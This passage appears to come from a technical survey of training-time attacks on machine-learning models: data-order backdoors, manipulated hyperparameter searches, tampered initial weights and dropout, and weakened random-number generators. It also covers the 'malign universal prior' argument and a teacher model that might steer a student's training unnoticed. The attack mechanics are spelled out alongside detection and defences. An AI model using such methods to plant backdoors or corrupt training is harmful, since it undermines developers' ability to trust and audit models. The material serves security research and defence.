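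Owhadi and colleagues were warning even careful users of Bayesian inference about models that nobody has attacked, and the other authors weren't writing about sabotage either. An attacker would need detailed knowledge of the data and control of the model's formula to use the notch, and a simpler change to the prior would usually be enough.

### Choosing which settings to try

Many developers never specify a prior, but they all choose hyperparameters. An attacker who controls these can affect the model directly. In the experiment by Jia and colleagues, for example, a lower learning rate helped a backdoor evade a detector. The attacker can also mislead developers about which training method works best. Developers usually compare methods by trying several settings for each and keeping the best result. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and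 How to Stop It* that the choice of settings to try can determine which method comes out best.

Cooper and colleagues began by repeating a well-known experiment that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with three optimisers. Plain SGD and Heavy Ball, which carries over part of the previous step, use the same learning rate for every weight. Adam is adaptive, meaning that it divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. The original experiment searched over learning rates but left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and Adam performed worse. When they also varied ε, a small constant added to the divisor, all three performed about equally well. They had expected this, because with a very large ε the divisor is almost the same for every weight and Adam behaves like Heavy Ball.

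In a second experiment they trained a language model with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov, a related optimiser, and varied only the learning rate. Nesterov won when they tried 1 and every multiple of 5 up to 40, but Heavy Ball won when they tried only 10, 20, 30 and 40. Leaving out some of the learning rates was enough to reverse the result.

Someone who wanted the team to adopt a particular product could exploit this without falsifying any runs, and an auditor who repeated the reported runs would get the same results. Cooper and colleagues stress that reproducible and even statistically significant results can support a wrong conclusion. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to ask about runs that were never made or reported.

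To work out a defence, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to deceive the researcher. The demon can run searches with any settings and random seeds, and can delete the records of any run, but it has only a limited amount of computing time, t, and cannot control the random number generator's output or the order of the data. A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe from deception if no demon with time t could lead the researcher to conclude that method A is better using one strategy, and to conclude the opposite using another. Cooper and colleagues prove that researchers can always prevent deception by accepting a conclusion only if the demon could not have produced its opposite, but checking this condition may be impractical.

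Their practical version uses random search, which draws settings at random from a chosen distribution. The researcher makes one long record of K × R trials, splits it into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The theorem guarantees safety if

R ≥ √(t · exp(γK) / K)

where γ limits how much the permitted search distributions may differ from one another. The square root favours the honest researcher, since a demon with 100 times as much computing time forces only a tenfold increase in R. But the cost rises steeply with γ. For K = 10 and γ = 1, the exponential term alone multiplies R by about 148. The defence is therefore affordable only if researchers first agree on a fairly narrow set of reasonable searches, and Cooper and colleagues say that what counts as reasonable is ultimately up to the research community.

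A looser version, tested on the CIFAR-10 comparison with 200 runs per optimiser, repeatedly drew small samples of runs and counted how often the majority supported each conclusion. In 78.8% of the draws, SGD did not beat Adam. A researcher would accept that conclusion if they required 75% agreement, but would conclude nothing if they required 80%. The practical advice is to report how one chose the range of settings and to widen it until performance starts to fall.

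### An attacker among the hypotheses

Solomonoff's universal prior, which belongs to a learner that exists only in theory, is meant to apply to any prediction problem. It considers every program that could print a sequence of data and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. To predict what comes next, the learner keeps the programs that match the data so far and takes a weighted vote among them. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a prior could be open to manipulation from the inside, and Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

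A short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings might evolve. These beings could work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior for important decisions. They could then make the part of their universe that the program prints match the data those people have seen, and change it when a decision depends on the prediction. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of predicting what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room.

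The beings matter only if their program has enough weight. The honest program has to describe our universe and where in it to find the sensor that recorded the data, which may take many bits. The beings could make their output easy to locate and imitate only sequences on which important decisions depend, so their program might be shorter. If it were ten bits shorter than the honest program, it would have 1,024 times the weight. Honest data would not remove this advantage as they did in the camera trials, because data reduce the weight of a hypothesis only if it predicts them badly, and this one predicts them perfectly until an important decision depends on its prediction.

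Nobody can carry out this attack on an existing system, since no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously because the universal prior doesn't assume that a computer inside the world is making the predictions. This seems to him to be an error that an attacker might exploit, though he still has many reservations. A reader who replied to Wyeth's post remained unconvinced, pointing out that the beings' strategy might fail if anyone tried to formalise it, and that the argument may not apply to the approximations a real machine would have to use. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks a more general argument could be made without the universal prior.

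The dispute over approximations is partly about speed. A learner that strongly favours fast programs would give little weight to one that simulates a universe. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* concedes that the theory would need revising if all practical prediction algorithms had this preference. But he does not think they must, because theories in physics can also take a very long time to compute.

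## Can the order of clean training data corrupt a model?

An attacker who edits a prior or a learning rate leaves a changed number in the software, where an auditor may find it. Someone who controls only how the examples reach the model can leave the road-sign team's photographs, labels and settings unchanged. Training a one-weight model on the same two examples gave 0.32 in one order and 0.4 in the other, so order affects the result. To exploit this, an attacker has to make the effect large and control its direction.

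### Two steps in two orders

Suppose training takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, starting from the weights θ. The first step moves the weights to θ − η∇A(θ), where ∇A is the gradient of A's loss and η is the learning rate. The second step uses B's gradient at this new point instead of at θ. If the first step was short, B's gradient there is approximately

∇B(θ) − η ∇²B(θ) ∇A(θ)

where ∇²B is the second derivative of B's loss, which measures how fast B's gradient changes as the weights move. (With many weights it is a table of numbers called the Hessian.) Adding up the two steps gives

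θ − η∇A(θ) − η∇B(θ) + η² ∇²B(θ) ∇A(θ)

The first three terms are the same whichever batch comes first. The last term depends on the order because it is the learning rate squared, times the second derivative of the later batch's loss, times the gradient of the earlier batch's loss. If B comes first, it becomes η² ∇²A(θ) ∇B(θ).

For example, let A's loss be ½(θ − 1)², which is smallest at 1, and B's loss be 2(θ + 1)², which is smallest at −1. Training starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.1. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.1, where B's gradient is 4.4, and the second step takes it to −0.34. If B comes first, the weight moves to −0.4, where A's gradient is −1.4, and the second step takes it to −0.26. The formula gives the same results. At θ = 0 the gradients are −1 for A and 4 for B, which moves the weight by −0.3 in either order. The second derivatives are 1 for A and 4 for B, so the last term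 is −0.04 when A comes first and +0.04 when B does. In each case the later batch has slightly more influence on the final weight.

The squared learning rate makes this correction small when steps are small. At η = 0.01, the shared movement is −0.03 and the last term is only 0.0004 either way, about 1% of the movement instead of 13%. But a training run has many steps, and when Shumailov and colleagues extend the formula to a whole epoch, every pair of batches contributes one such term. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 1,563 batches of 32, which gives about 1.2 million pairs. The differences between sequences tend to cancel when the order is random, but an attacker can choose a sequence in which they add up. The formula explains the effect but cannot predict the outcome of a real run, because the terms it leaves out also grow with the number of batches.

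### Sorting examples by difficulty

Calculating all those second derivatives would take too much computation, so Shumailov and colleagues' attacker ranks examples by their loss instead. The attacker can do this because an example that the model gets badly wrong usually has a large gradient, and one it gets right has a gradient near zero.

A white-box attacker reads the loss from the model itself. The black-box attacker in this work cannot query the model, and instead trains a surrogate, a separate and usually smaller network, on the same batches. During the first epoch, this attacker only copies the examples and trains the surrogate. From the second epoch on, the attacker ranks the stored examples by the surrogate's loss and sends them to the real model in a chosen order: from easy to hard, from hard to easy, alternately from both ends of the ranking, or outwards from its middle. The surrogate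 can be much weaker than its target, and LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, was good enough to attack a ResNet-18. The black-box attacks did about as much damage as the white-box ones.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish reordering, which changes the sequence of batches but keeps each batch intact, from reshuffling, which moves individual examples between batches. In both, every example still appears once per epoch. The researchers tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and AGNews, a collection of news items classified by topic. The table gives test accuracy for the order that runs outwards from the middle, with batches of 32.

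| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering, first epoch's batches reused | 78.7% | 53.1% | 90.9% |
| Reordering, new batches every epoch | 90.2% | 72.4% | 90.7% |
| Reshuffling, first epoch's data reused | 26.1% | 18.0% | 65.9% |
| Reshuffling, new data every epoch | 35.2% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

The 26.1% score overstates the attacked model's performance. It is the best score from the whole run, and the network reached it in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only observing. In almost all later epochs, the network did no better than guessing. Reordering is harder to notice during training because the CIFAR-10 network still fitted 99.4% of its training images, so the team would see the damage only on the test set.

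The third row weakens the evidence that reordering does harm. When the attacker worked with new batches every epoch, no order lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than about 1.6 points. Image training normally crops and rotates each picture at random in every epoch, but an attacker who replays the first epoch also repeats its crops. Since the comparison is with normal training, some of the 12-point loss may come from this repetition and not from the order. Reshuffling still severely damaged the CIFAR-10 network even with new data. The text results are the least certain, since each figure comes from a single run and Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation for language tasks at up to 15 points.

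Their theory gives a reason why reshuffling does more harm. For a model with one weight and small steps, they prove that sorting batches from the largest gradient to the smallest is sure to raise the expected order-dependent term if

σ/μ ≥ √π (M/m − 1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients, which are assumed to follow a normal distribution, and all second derivatives lie between m and M. Suppose the second derivatives differ by at most 20%, so that the right-hand side is 0.35, and the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation equal to their mean. Sorted examples then meet the condition, since σ/μ is 1. Random batches of 32 are much more alike, because averaging divides the standard deviation by √32. This lowers σ/μ to 0.18, so the guarantee does not apply.

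### Interfering for one epoch

An attacker can do lasting damage by reordering the data in a single epoch. Shumailov and colleagues trained a network normally, attacked it only in the tenth epoch and then returned to random order. Sorting the batches from easy to hard in that epoch left accuracy three points lower at epoch 100. The most damaging order put only one class in each batch.

The weakness is not limited to neural networks. It also appeared in an experiment that fitted a straight line, with two parameters, to points scattered around y = 2x + 17. When the examples arrived one at a time, sorted by error, the parameters kept swinging around the best values. With batches of four, the swings died down and the line converged. Larger learning rates made the swings worse, as expected if the effect of order grows with the square of the learning rate.

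For some well-behaved problems, theory limits the harm an attacker can do by reordering training data. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) covers minimax problems, in which one set of variables is adjusted to lower a loss while another is adjusted to raise it. It proves that two standard algorithms still converge when an adversary chooses the order of the examples in every epoch. After enough epochs, the main part of the error shrinks roughly as 1/K², where K is the number of epochs. In that setting the attacker can waste the team's time and money but cannot prevent learning forever. The proofs do not cover ordinary deep networks, where Shumailov and colleagues saw accuracy collapse.

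### A backdoor made from genuine examples

Reordering and reshuffling make a model worse in general, and this shows up on a test set. To plant a backdoor, the attacker must push the weights in one particular direction. An ordinary poisoner would add images that carry the trigger and a false label, and their gradient would move the weights in that direction. But the update rule uses only the average gradient of a batch, and a batch of clean images may have nearly the same average.

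Shumailov and colleagues' attacker therefore prepares a poisoned batch in private and computes its gradient. The attacker then draws 300 random batches of genuine, correctly labelled images and picks the one whose gradient is closest to the poisoned batch's. Training on this batch changes the model roughly as the poisoned one would have. This is replacement, the third kind of interference, because some examples may now appear several times and others not at all.

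Shumailov and colleagues also estimate how many batches the attacker must draw to find a good match. With one weight and normally distributed gradients, getting within a tenth of a standard deviation of a target that lies one standard deviation from the mean takes about 60 draws for a 95% chance of success. A target three standard deviations away takes more than 3,000. Matching ten independent weights that closely, each with a target at one standard deviation, would take around 40 trillion. A real network has millions of weights, so 300 draws can only give a rough match. They found that this was often enough, because later batches make up for the errors of earlier ones. Some targets can't be matched with any number of draws. For example, if every genuine batch pushes the second weight exactly twice as hard as the first, no choice of batches pushes both equally.

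The main experiment used VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The attacker inserted up to 20 chosen batches for every 50,000 ordinary examples over ten epochs and then supplied 80 more, although most models had picked up the backdoor after three to five. The trigger was a flag-like pattern across the image. With white-box access, 91% of test images carrying the trigger were classified as the attacker's chosen class, with a standard deviation of 13 points across target classes. With black-box access, the figure was 68% ± 19. Conventional poisoning with altered images and labels reached 99%, while a model with no backdoor gave the chosen class about 10% of the time, as expected with ten classes. In the white-box case, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 79.6% to 78.5%, so the usual test score would not reveal the attack.

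These are the best results for each kind of access. The white-box figure fell to 77% with batches of 64 and to 69% with batches of 128, and the black-box attack reached only 56% with batches of 32. Another trigger, nine white lines across the top of the image, worked at most 34% of the time with white-box access and 18% without. Shumailov and colleagues explain that the method mainly controls the mistakes a model would make anyway on inputs far from its training data. Even the clean model misread roughly 30% of the images with a trigger. A small yellow note on a stop sign might therefore be harder to use as a trigger than a pattern that covers the whole picture, though they did not test such a note.

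Shumailov and colleagues measured the backdoors straight after the chosen batches, so it is unclear how long they would last if normal training continued. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a backdoor planted with conventional poison at the start of training faded almost completely under later clean data. Collecting more photographs beforehand may not help the road-sign team. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a larger dataset makes the attack more effective because it gives the attacker more genuine batches to choose from.

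The same idea works without changing the order of the data. In *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022), the attacker controls the random crops, distortions and blends applied to training images, and picks the ones that make a genuine batch imitate a poisoned one. This was considerably more efficient than drawing batches at random, and the resulting images look like ordinary augmented images.

### What access the attacker needs

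All these attacks require a training-level attacker who can intercept examples between storage and the model, read them, hold them back and send others in their place. The black-box version also needs enough computing power to train a surrogate alongside the real model, and the white-box version needs the model's current weights at every step.

An audit of the stored files would find nothing, so a record of which examples reached the model would be more useful. After a replacement attack, counting the examples in that record would show that some appeared too often. Reordering and reshuffling don't change the counts, so the auditor would have to examine the sequence for signs such as difficult examples repeatedly arriving together. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes, among other things, fixing the order in advance so that the team can later check whether the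 training run followed it. Normally a random number generator sets the order, so an attacker could also tamper with the generator.

Many developers probably don't check how their code shuffles training data. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports a search of public code on GitHub that found about 10,800 files that shuffle the examples and then divide them into batches, and 290 that divide first and shuffle afterwards. The second method randomises the order of the batches but not which examples share one. Nobody had attacked these projects, and the mistake may do little harm in most of them, but an attacker who made the same change would not stand out.

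### Order as a source of information

The attacks above mostly damage a model or add one behaviour to it. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), a March preprint by an independent researcher, claims more broadly that the order of training data can determine what a network learns and whether it learns anything useful. Its theory starts from the same order-dependent term as the derivation above, and its experiment uses a very simple task.

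The task was addition on a clock with 9,973 hours, where the count returns to zero after 9,972. LeDoux trained a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible sums and tested it on a million others. Four runs used the same starting weights, examples and settings and differed only in the order of the examples.

| Order of the examples | Test accuracy |
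|---|---|
| New random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% after 659 epochs |
| Sorted by the first number's remainder on division by 99, then by the first number | 99.5% after 487 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

With the usual random shuffling, the network memorised its training sums and failed on new ones. Sorting by answer prevented it from learning even the training sums. Networks often solve clock arithmetic by representing numbers as waves. In the network that saw the examples sorted by remainder, the strongest wave repeated 101 times around the clock, or about once every 99 numbers. This matches the step of 99 in the sorting rule, which appears in no individual example. LeDoux repeated this order with six random seeds, each with a different sample of sums. The same wave was the strongest every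 time, although one network stalled at 20% to 25% accuracy.

LeDoux ran the random-order baseline with only one seed at this size, so the 0.30% comes from a single network. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of batch order from the effect of grouping, because repeating one sequence puts the same examples together in a batch every epoch. The grouping could matter as much as the order of the batches. LeDoux acknowledges this and treats the two as a single factor.

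The size of the effect also depends on how much training data the network had. With a clock of 97 hours and about a quarter of all sums in the training set, every order except sorting by answer worked, and the fixed orders were only slightly faster. In one comparison over five seeds, random shuffling needed 253 epochs and the fixed orders 230. The gap grew when LeDoux weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights that helps networks generalise. Random shuffling then needed 1,776 epochs, and the better of the two fixed orders needed 1,206.

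LeDoux concludes that someone who controls the order could steer what a model learns without content audits detecting it, since every example is legitimate and the overall collection is unchanged. This is correct for audits of the stored dataset, but less convincing for anyone who can see the batches. The training set contains about 30 sums for each first number, so a batch of 256 from the list sorted by remainder holds only about nine different first numbers. When LeDoux sorted by answer, each batch covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers. An inspector who opened a few batches would notice either pattern. The repeated random order would look normal in any one batch, but comparing two epochs would reveal it.

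To estimate how much of a gradient was due to data order, LeDoux ran three additional epochs in new random orders from a saved copy of the network, averaged their gradients, and attributed to order the part of the real epoch's gradient that did not point in the direction of that average. That part made up between 83% and 89% of the gradient's size under all four orders, including the random one, so its size cannot be used to distinguish a manipulated order from an innocent one. Other measurements, such as the similarity between successive batches' gradients, did differ between the runs, but LeDoux has not turned them into a reliable detector.

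LeDoux is less worried about a human attacker than about a training arrangement in which one model, the teacher, selects or generates data for another, and developers reward the teacher for the second model's results. The teacher might arrive at effective orders without anyone intending it. LeDoux argues this from theory and did not test it. The suggested precaution is to have an independent process shuffle whatever the teacher supplies.

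### A small effect on handwritten digits

Reordering a few examples at the start of training had a much smaller effect in *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The attack exploits a weakness of ReLU, a common component that passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and receives no gradient, so it may never recover. The attacker looks for a sequence of genuine examples that pushes many units into this state.

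The attacker starts with 5,000 candidate images and the model's exact weights. At each step, the attacker tries every remaining candidate and keeps the one that most reduces the sum of the weights in a chosen layer. In the tests, the model trained on the selected images before the rest of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Ordering 100 images lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Ordering 50 lowered it to 95.67% and ordering 20 to 95.39%, so the damage did not grow steadily with the number of images. Each figure comes from one run, and all the attacked models kept improving as training continued.

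The search takes a lot of computation for such a result. The published procedure replays the whole sequence so far for every candidate, so choosing 100 images takes about 25 million single-image updates, while the five epochs of training process only 300,000 images. The attack also manipulated less than 0.2% of the data, whereas Shumailov and colleagues rearranged the whole training set in successive epochs. Li and colleagues did more damage by adding 200 synthetic images to a randomly shuffled training set, which usually left accuracy at around 86% to 88%.

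### Language models

The order-dependent term exists for any network with curved losses, including large models, but it is unclear whether an attacker could use it there. LeDoux points out that clock arithmetic is unusually favourable, because almost any fixed order of numbers on a clock contains some periodic pattern that helps with the task. An order of photographs or sentences is not guaranteed to contain a helpful pattern. A large model also learns thousands of features at once, and an order that favours one may do nothing for the rest.

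Shumailov and colleagues tried their backdoor on text, with 50 commas as the trigger. With white-box access and batches of 32, it succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 16% for a clean model. The success rate fell to 36% with batches of 64 and 5% with batches of 128. Their classifier averages the numerical codes of the words in a news item and passes the result through two simple layers, so it is very different from a modern language model.

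Research on larger language models shows that the order of training data can matter, but not that anyone can exploit it. The evidence is mixed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. In *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026), two deliberate orderings made training more stable and improved results across several model sizes. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models from the Pythia family in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same phases of learning. The gap in stability between random and sorted order was clearest in the small models and narrowed as the models grew. This gives some reason to doubt that the dramatic results on small networks would carry over to larger models, although these researchers were trying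 to improve training, not to find the most harmful order.

Pretraining also gives the attacker less opportunity. Shumailov and colleagues' attacker copies the data during the first epoch and interferes from the second, but current language models are trained on the same text only a limited number of times. An attacker inside the storage system could read ahead, but would have to rank or search an enormous collection before training reached it.

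The order of training data can also leave evidence in the finished model. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after existing language models were further trained on several sets of facts in sequence, a direction in their internal activity reflected when each set had arrived. This direction persisted through long additional training on shuffled data. An inspector with white-box access might one day use such a signal to check a developer's account of the training order, but the experiments involved no attacker, and the models had at most 8 billion weights and learned these facts from a simple artificial dataset.

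## Can the random numbers used in training be turned against it?

The random number generator that sets the order of the training examples is also used for many other choices in a training run. It calculates its pseudorandom numbers from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the method can calculate the same sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists where machine learning uses such numbers and which distribution each use requires. The road-sign team would draw them at five points.

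| What the draw decides | What developers assume about it |
|---|---|
| Which photographs go into the training, validation and test sets | Every way of shuffling the collection is equally likely |
| Which photographs form the next batch | Every photograph is equally likely |
| How to crop, flip or recolour a photograph | Every setting within a chosen range is equally likely |
| The starting weights | Independent draws from a normal or uniform distribution around zero, narrower for larger layers |
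| Which units dropout switches off | Every unit has the same chance, whatever the others do |

An attacker can target the seed, the generator, or the functions that turn the generator's output into the random draws used in training. The attacks on batch order and augmentation described earlier target those functions. Someone who controls the random numbers may also be able to hide a backdoor in the model, as described in the section on undetectable backdoors.

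### Starting weights that block learning

In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) attacked the starting weights by changing only their positions. A tampered library draws the weights as usual and then rearranges them, which leaves their mean, variance and histogram unchanged.

The attack works on two neighbouring layers of ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. Suppose the first layer has two units with two inputs each, and the random draw produced the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. The attacker gives both negative weights to the first unit and both positive ones to the second. Developers usually scale inputs to between 0 and 1. With inputs of 0.6 and 0.9, the first unit computes −0.3 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.54, so it outputs 0. The second computes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.48. The attacker arranges the next layer's weights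 so that every unit multiplies the 0 by a positive weight and the 0.48 by a negative one. Every sum is then negative, so every unit in that layer outputs 0.

Any other positive inputs would give the same result, because the result depends only on the signs. Training never repairs the blocked units, just as it never repairs the silenced ReLU units described earlier. A random draw that nobody has tampered with is very unlikely to produce this arrangement in a large layer. If half the weights in a layer are negative, the chance that they all land in the first half of the table is 1 in 6 for four weights and about 1 in 10²⁹ for a hundred.

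Deeper in a network, some inputs may be negative, so Grosse and colleagues also calculated how often a unit with only negative weights outputs zero. If the inputs' standard deviation equals their mean and the unit has no bias (a constant added to the sum), their formula gives about 98% for a unit with 10 inputs and almost 100% for one with 100. The formula depends on the data only through that mean and standard deviation, and changing them makes little difference, so collecting more photographs would not help the road-sign team.

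A network that learns nothing would alert its owner, so the attacker has to leave some of it working. Grosse and colleagues first tried sorting fewer of the weights, but the fully connected networks either failed completely or later recovered normal accuracy. They had more success shifting the second table of weights by a few positions, which leaves a chosen number of units active. Ten active units were enough for normal accuracy on MNIST, so the attacker must leave fewer than that. For each setting, they tested 50 networks with different seeds. Accuracy fell from above 98% to at most 50% on MNIST, and from above 90% to about 50% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. A small convolutional network fell from 65% to about 50% on CIFAR-10.

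### Would a competent user notice?

During the attack, the loss fell in a way that looked normal. To see whether users would find the cause, Grosse and colleagues read advice on two programming forums, in late 2019 and early 2020, about neural networks that performed badly. In reply to the 115 relevant questions, people mostly suggested looking for bugs, checking the data or changing the model. Only four questions drew advice that could have exposed the attack, and three of those concerned networks that were plainly not learning. The advice on the fourth was to check the gradients, but under this attack the gradients are mathematically correct.

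Forum advice from that time is weak evidence of how a careful engineer would respond today. Anyone with experience would be suspicious of a 50% score on MNIST, but nobody knows in advance what score to expect on a new problem such as the team's road signs. The team might conclude that the task was hard, or buy more data. If it thought to check the starting weights, it would find the attack within minutes. In an unattacked layer with 784 inputs, about half of each unit's weights are positive, give or take a few percentage points, while the attacked layer contains units with no positive weights. Redrawing the weights with a different library would remove the problem.

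Modern networks may also be harder to attack this way. Many centre each unit's values on zero within a batch, or let a layer's input bypass the layer. Either feature should let some signal through, and Grosse and colleagues' networks had neither.

### Choosing which units to drop

In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) chose which units dropout switched off, without tampering with the starting weights. Their attacker switches off the same share of units as ordinary dropout and scales up the remaining values in the same way, so an auditor who checks only the share and the scaling finds nothing wrong.

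Switching off the first half of every batch lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 82.8% to 79.4%. When the attacker always switched off the units with the largest values, accuracy fell to 10.5%, about the same as guessing, and on MNIST it fell from 97.4% to 12.1%. A unit that is switched off receives no correction in that step, so the parts of the layer that respond most strongly never learn. The attack needs a high dropout rate, and models recovered much of their accuracy when the rate was 0.1 instead of 0.5.

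A subtler version reserves a tenth of the units in one layer and lets them learn only from a handful of examples of a single class. These units then favour that class whatever the picture shows. On CIFAR-100, the share of pictures the model labelled "apple" that really were apples fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy was 61.2%, against an average of 60.9% for honest runs. Yuan and colleagues report the attacker's best run here, arguing that a real attacker could also pick the best of several. A user could detect the damage by checking the results for each class.

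Yuan and colleagues argue that a dishonest cloud provider could blame chance, since ordinary dropout might have made the same choices. That excuse would fail for the cruder attacks, because at a dropout rate of one half, the chance of switching off all 100 units of a layer for one particular photograph is less than 1 in 10³⁰. But the auditor would need a record of which units were off at every step, which Yuan and colleagues consider too expensive to keep.

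### A certificate based on noise

Developers also use random numbers to test a trained model's predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, study a method that guarantees that small alterations to an image cannot change the answer. The software adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the copies, more than half, get that answer, no alteration smaller than

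R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

In the proof, the worst possible classifier that gives the answer for a share p of the copies has a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. Moving the image a distance d towards that boundary lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. The share stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

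For example, suppose the team uses noise with σ = 0.5, and the model labels 80% of the noisy copies of a photograph "stop". Since Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, the certified radius is 0.42. An attacker then secretly narrows the noise, so the copies stay closer to the original photograph and more of them keep the label. If the share p labeled "stop" rises to 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, and the software reports a radius of 1.16 because it still multiplies by the configured 0.5. If the boundary is flat, narrowing the noise to σ = 0.18 is enough to cause this. An alteration of size 0.5 could then change the label from "stop" to another sign, although the certificate rules this out.

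Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from thousands of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. The limit allows for bad luck in the sampling but assumes that the noise has the right distribution.

### Changing one bit in 64

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked this assumption by altering the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python. The generator produces 64 bits at a time. To convert them into normally distributed noise, NumPy uses 8 bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit for the sign and the other 55 for the position within the slice. The most damaging attack changed only the sign bit, so that some negative numbers became positive.

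They tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 images. With every negative number made positive, the software overstated the radius by at least half for 28% of the images that kept their label, and by a factor of 81 in the worst case. The factor of 81 is less serious than it seems, because with their settings the software can report a radius of at most about 0.8, so that image's radius with unaltered numbers must have been about 0.01 or less. The number of correct predictions also fell from 374 to 314, which a careful user might notice.

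The mildest version changed every fifth negative number. The model still correctly classified 363 of the 374 images it had classified correctly before, and the software overstated the certified radius by at least half for 9% of images. Such overstatement could matter in practice, since Cohen and colleagues had found that attackers succeeded about 17% of the time when they could alter an image by 1.5 times its certified radius, and 53% of the time at twice the radius.

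Dahiya and colleagues ran the mild version of the attack through NIST's suite of 15 statistical tests for random bits. The simplest test counts ones and zeros. The attack leaves every 64 bits short by 0.1 ones on average, so a million bits contain about 1,560 too few, while chance alone usually produces a deviation of about 500. Only 299 of 1,000 million-bit streams passed, far below the 980 NIST expects. In 10,000 bits, the shortage is about 16 and the normal variation about 50, so the test would rarely detect the attack. At a million bits, three of the tests exposed every version of the attack. The claim that NIST's tests miss it therefore holds only for shorter samples, though NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for those three tests.

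Testing the converted noise detects some attacks better than testing the raw bits. A standard normality test on 5,000 values easily detected the mild sign attack, but a version that altered the slice bits passed. Dahiya and colleagues needed 100,000 values for all six of their normality tests to expose every altered generator, and at that size one test also rejected the unaltered generator. They recommend testing both the raw bits and the converted noise. The NIST suite takes hours, too long to run continuously during training.

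Tampering with a generator requires deep access to the software, but it has happened. Dahiya and colleagues cite Dual EC DRBG, which the US National Security Agency weakened and the security company RSA made the default generator in one of its encryption libraries.

### Thirteen frameworks and a guard

Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 frameworks and libraries and found that some start from predictable seeds. Keras, an interface for building neural networks, uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default, and the 32-bit Windows version of PyTorch uses the system time. JAX, Google's numerical framework, leaves the choice of seed to its users. Anyone who works out the seed can calculate a training run's starting weights, batch order and dropout choices, although changing them requires further access.

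Predictable seeds are most dangerous for differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training so that nobody can learn much about any one person's data. TensorFlow Federated, which trains one model across many people's devices, takes the seed for some of this noise from the server's clock. At a precision of one microsecond, a participant who knows the start time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try, and can subtract the noise after finding the right one.

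Privacy noise therefore needs a cryptographically secure generator, whose output nobody with realistic computing power can distinguish from true randomness. Only two of the libraries offered one for this purpose. A generator can pass statistical tests without being cryptographically secure. Dahiya and colleagues call NumPy's default generator cryptographically secure, but Prabhu and colleagues say that none of NumPy's generators are. Most of the frameworks did not check that their random draws followed the intended distributions.

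The researchers built a tool, RNGGuard, and tested it mainly on PyTorch. It finds the functions that depend on random numbers and replaces the insecure ones while the program runs. Static mode enforces safe seeds and supplies secure generators for privacy noise. Dynamic mode also tests the numbers as training uses them. One epoch on CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds without the tool, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. For training with differential privacy, running the tests in parallel and checking only every tenth sequence cut the time from 571 to 108 seconds, about twice the 55 seconds it took without the tool.

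RNGGuard caught an altered initialisation function that drew weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. It might not catch Grosse and colleagues' attack, which rearranges weights that were drawn correctly. Those weights would pass a test that compares all the values in a layer with a bell curve, because the test ignores their order. Testing only the first 100 values in the table would detect the attack, because they are all negative, but Prabhu and colleagues did not try this.

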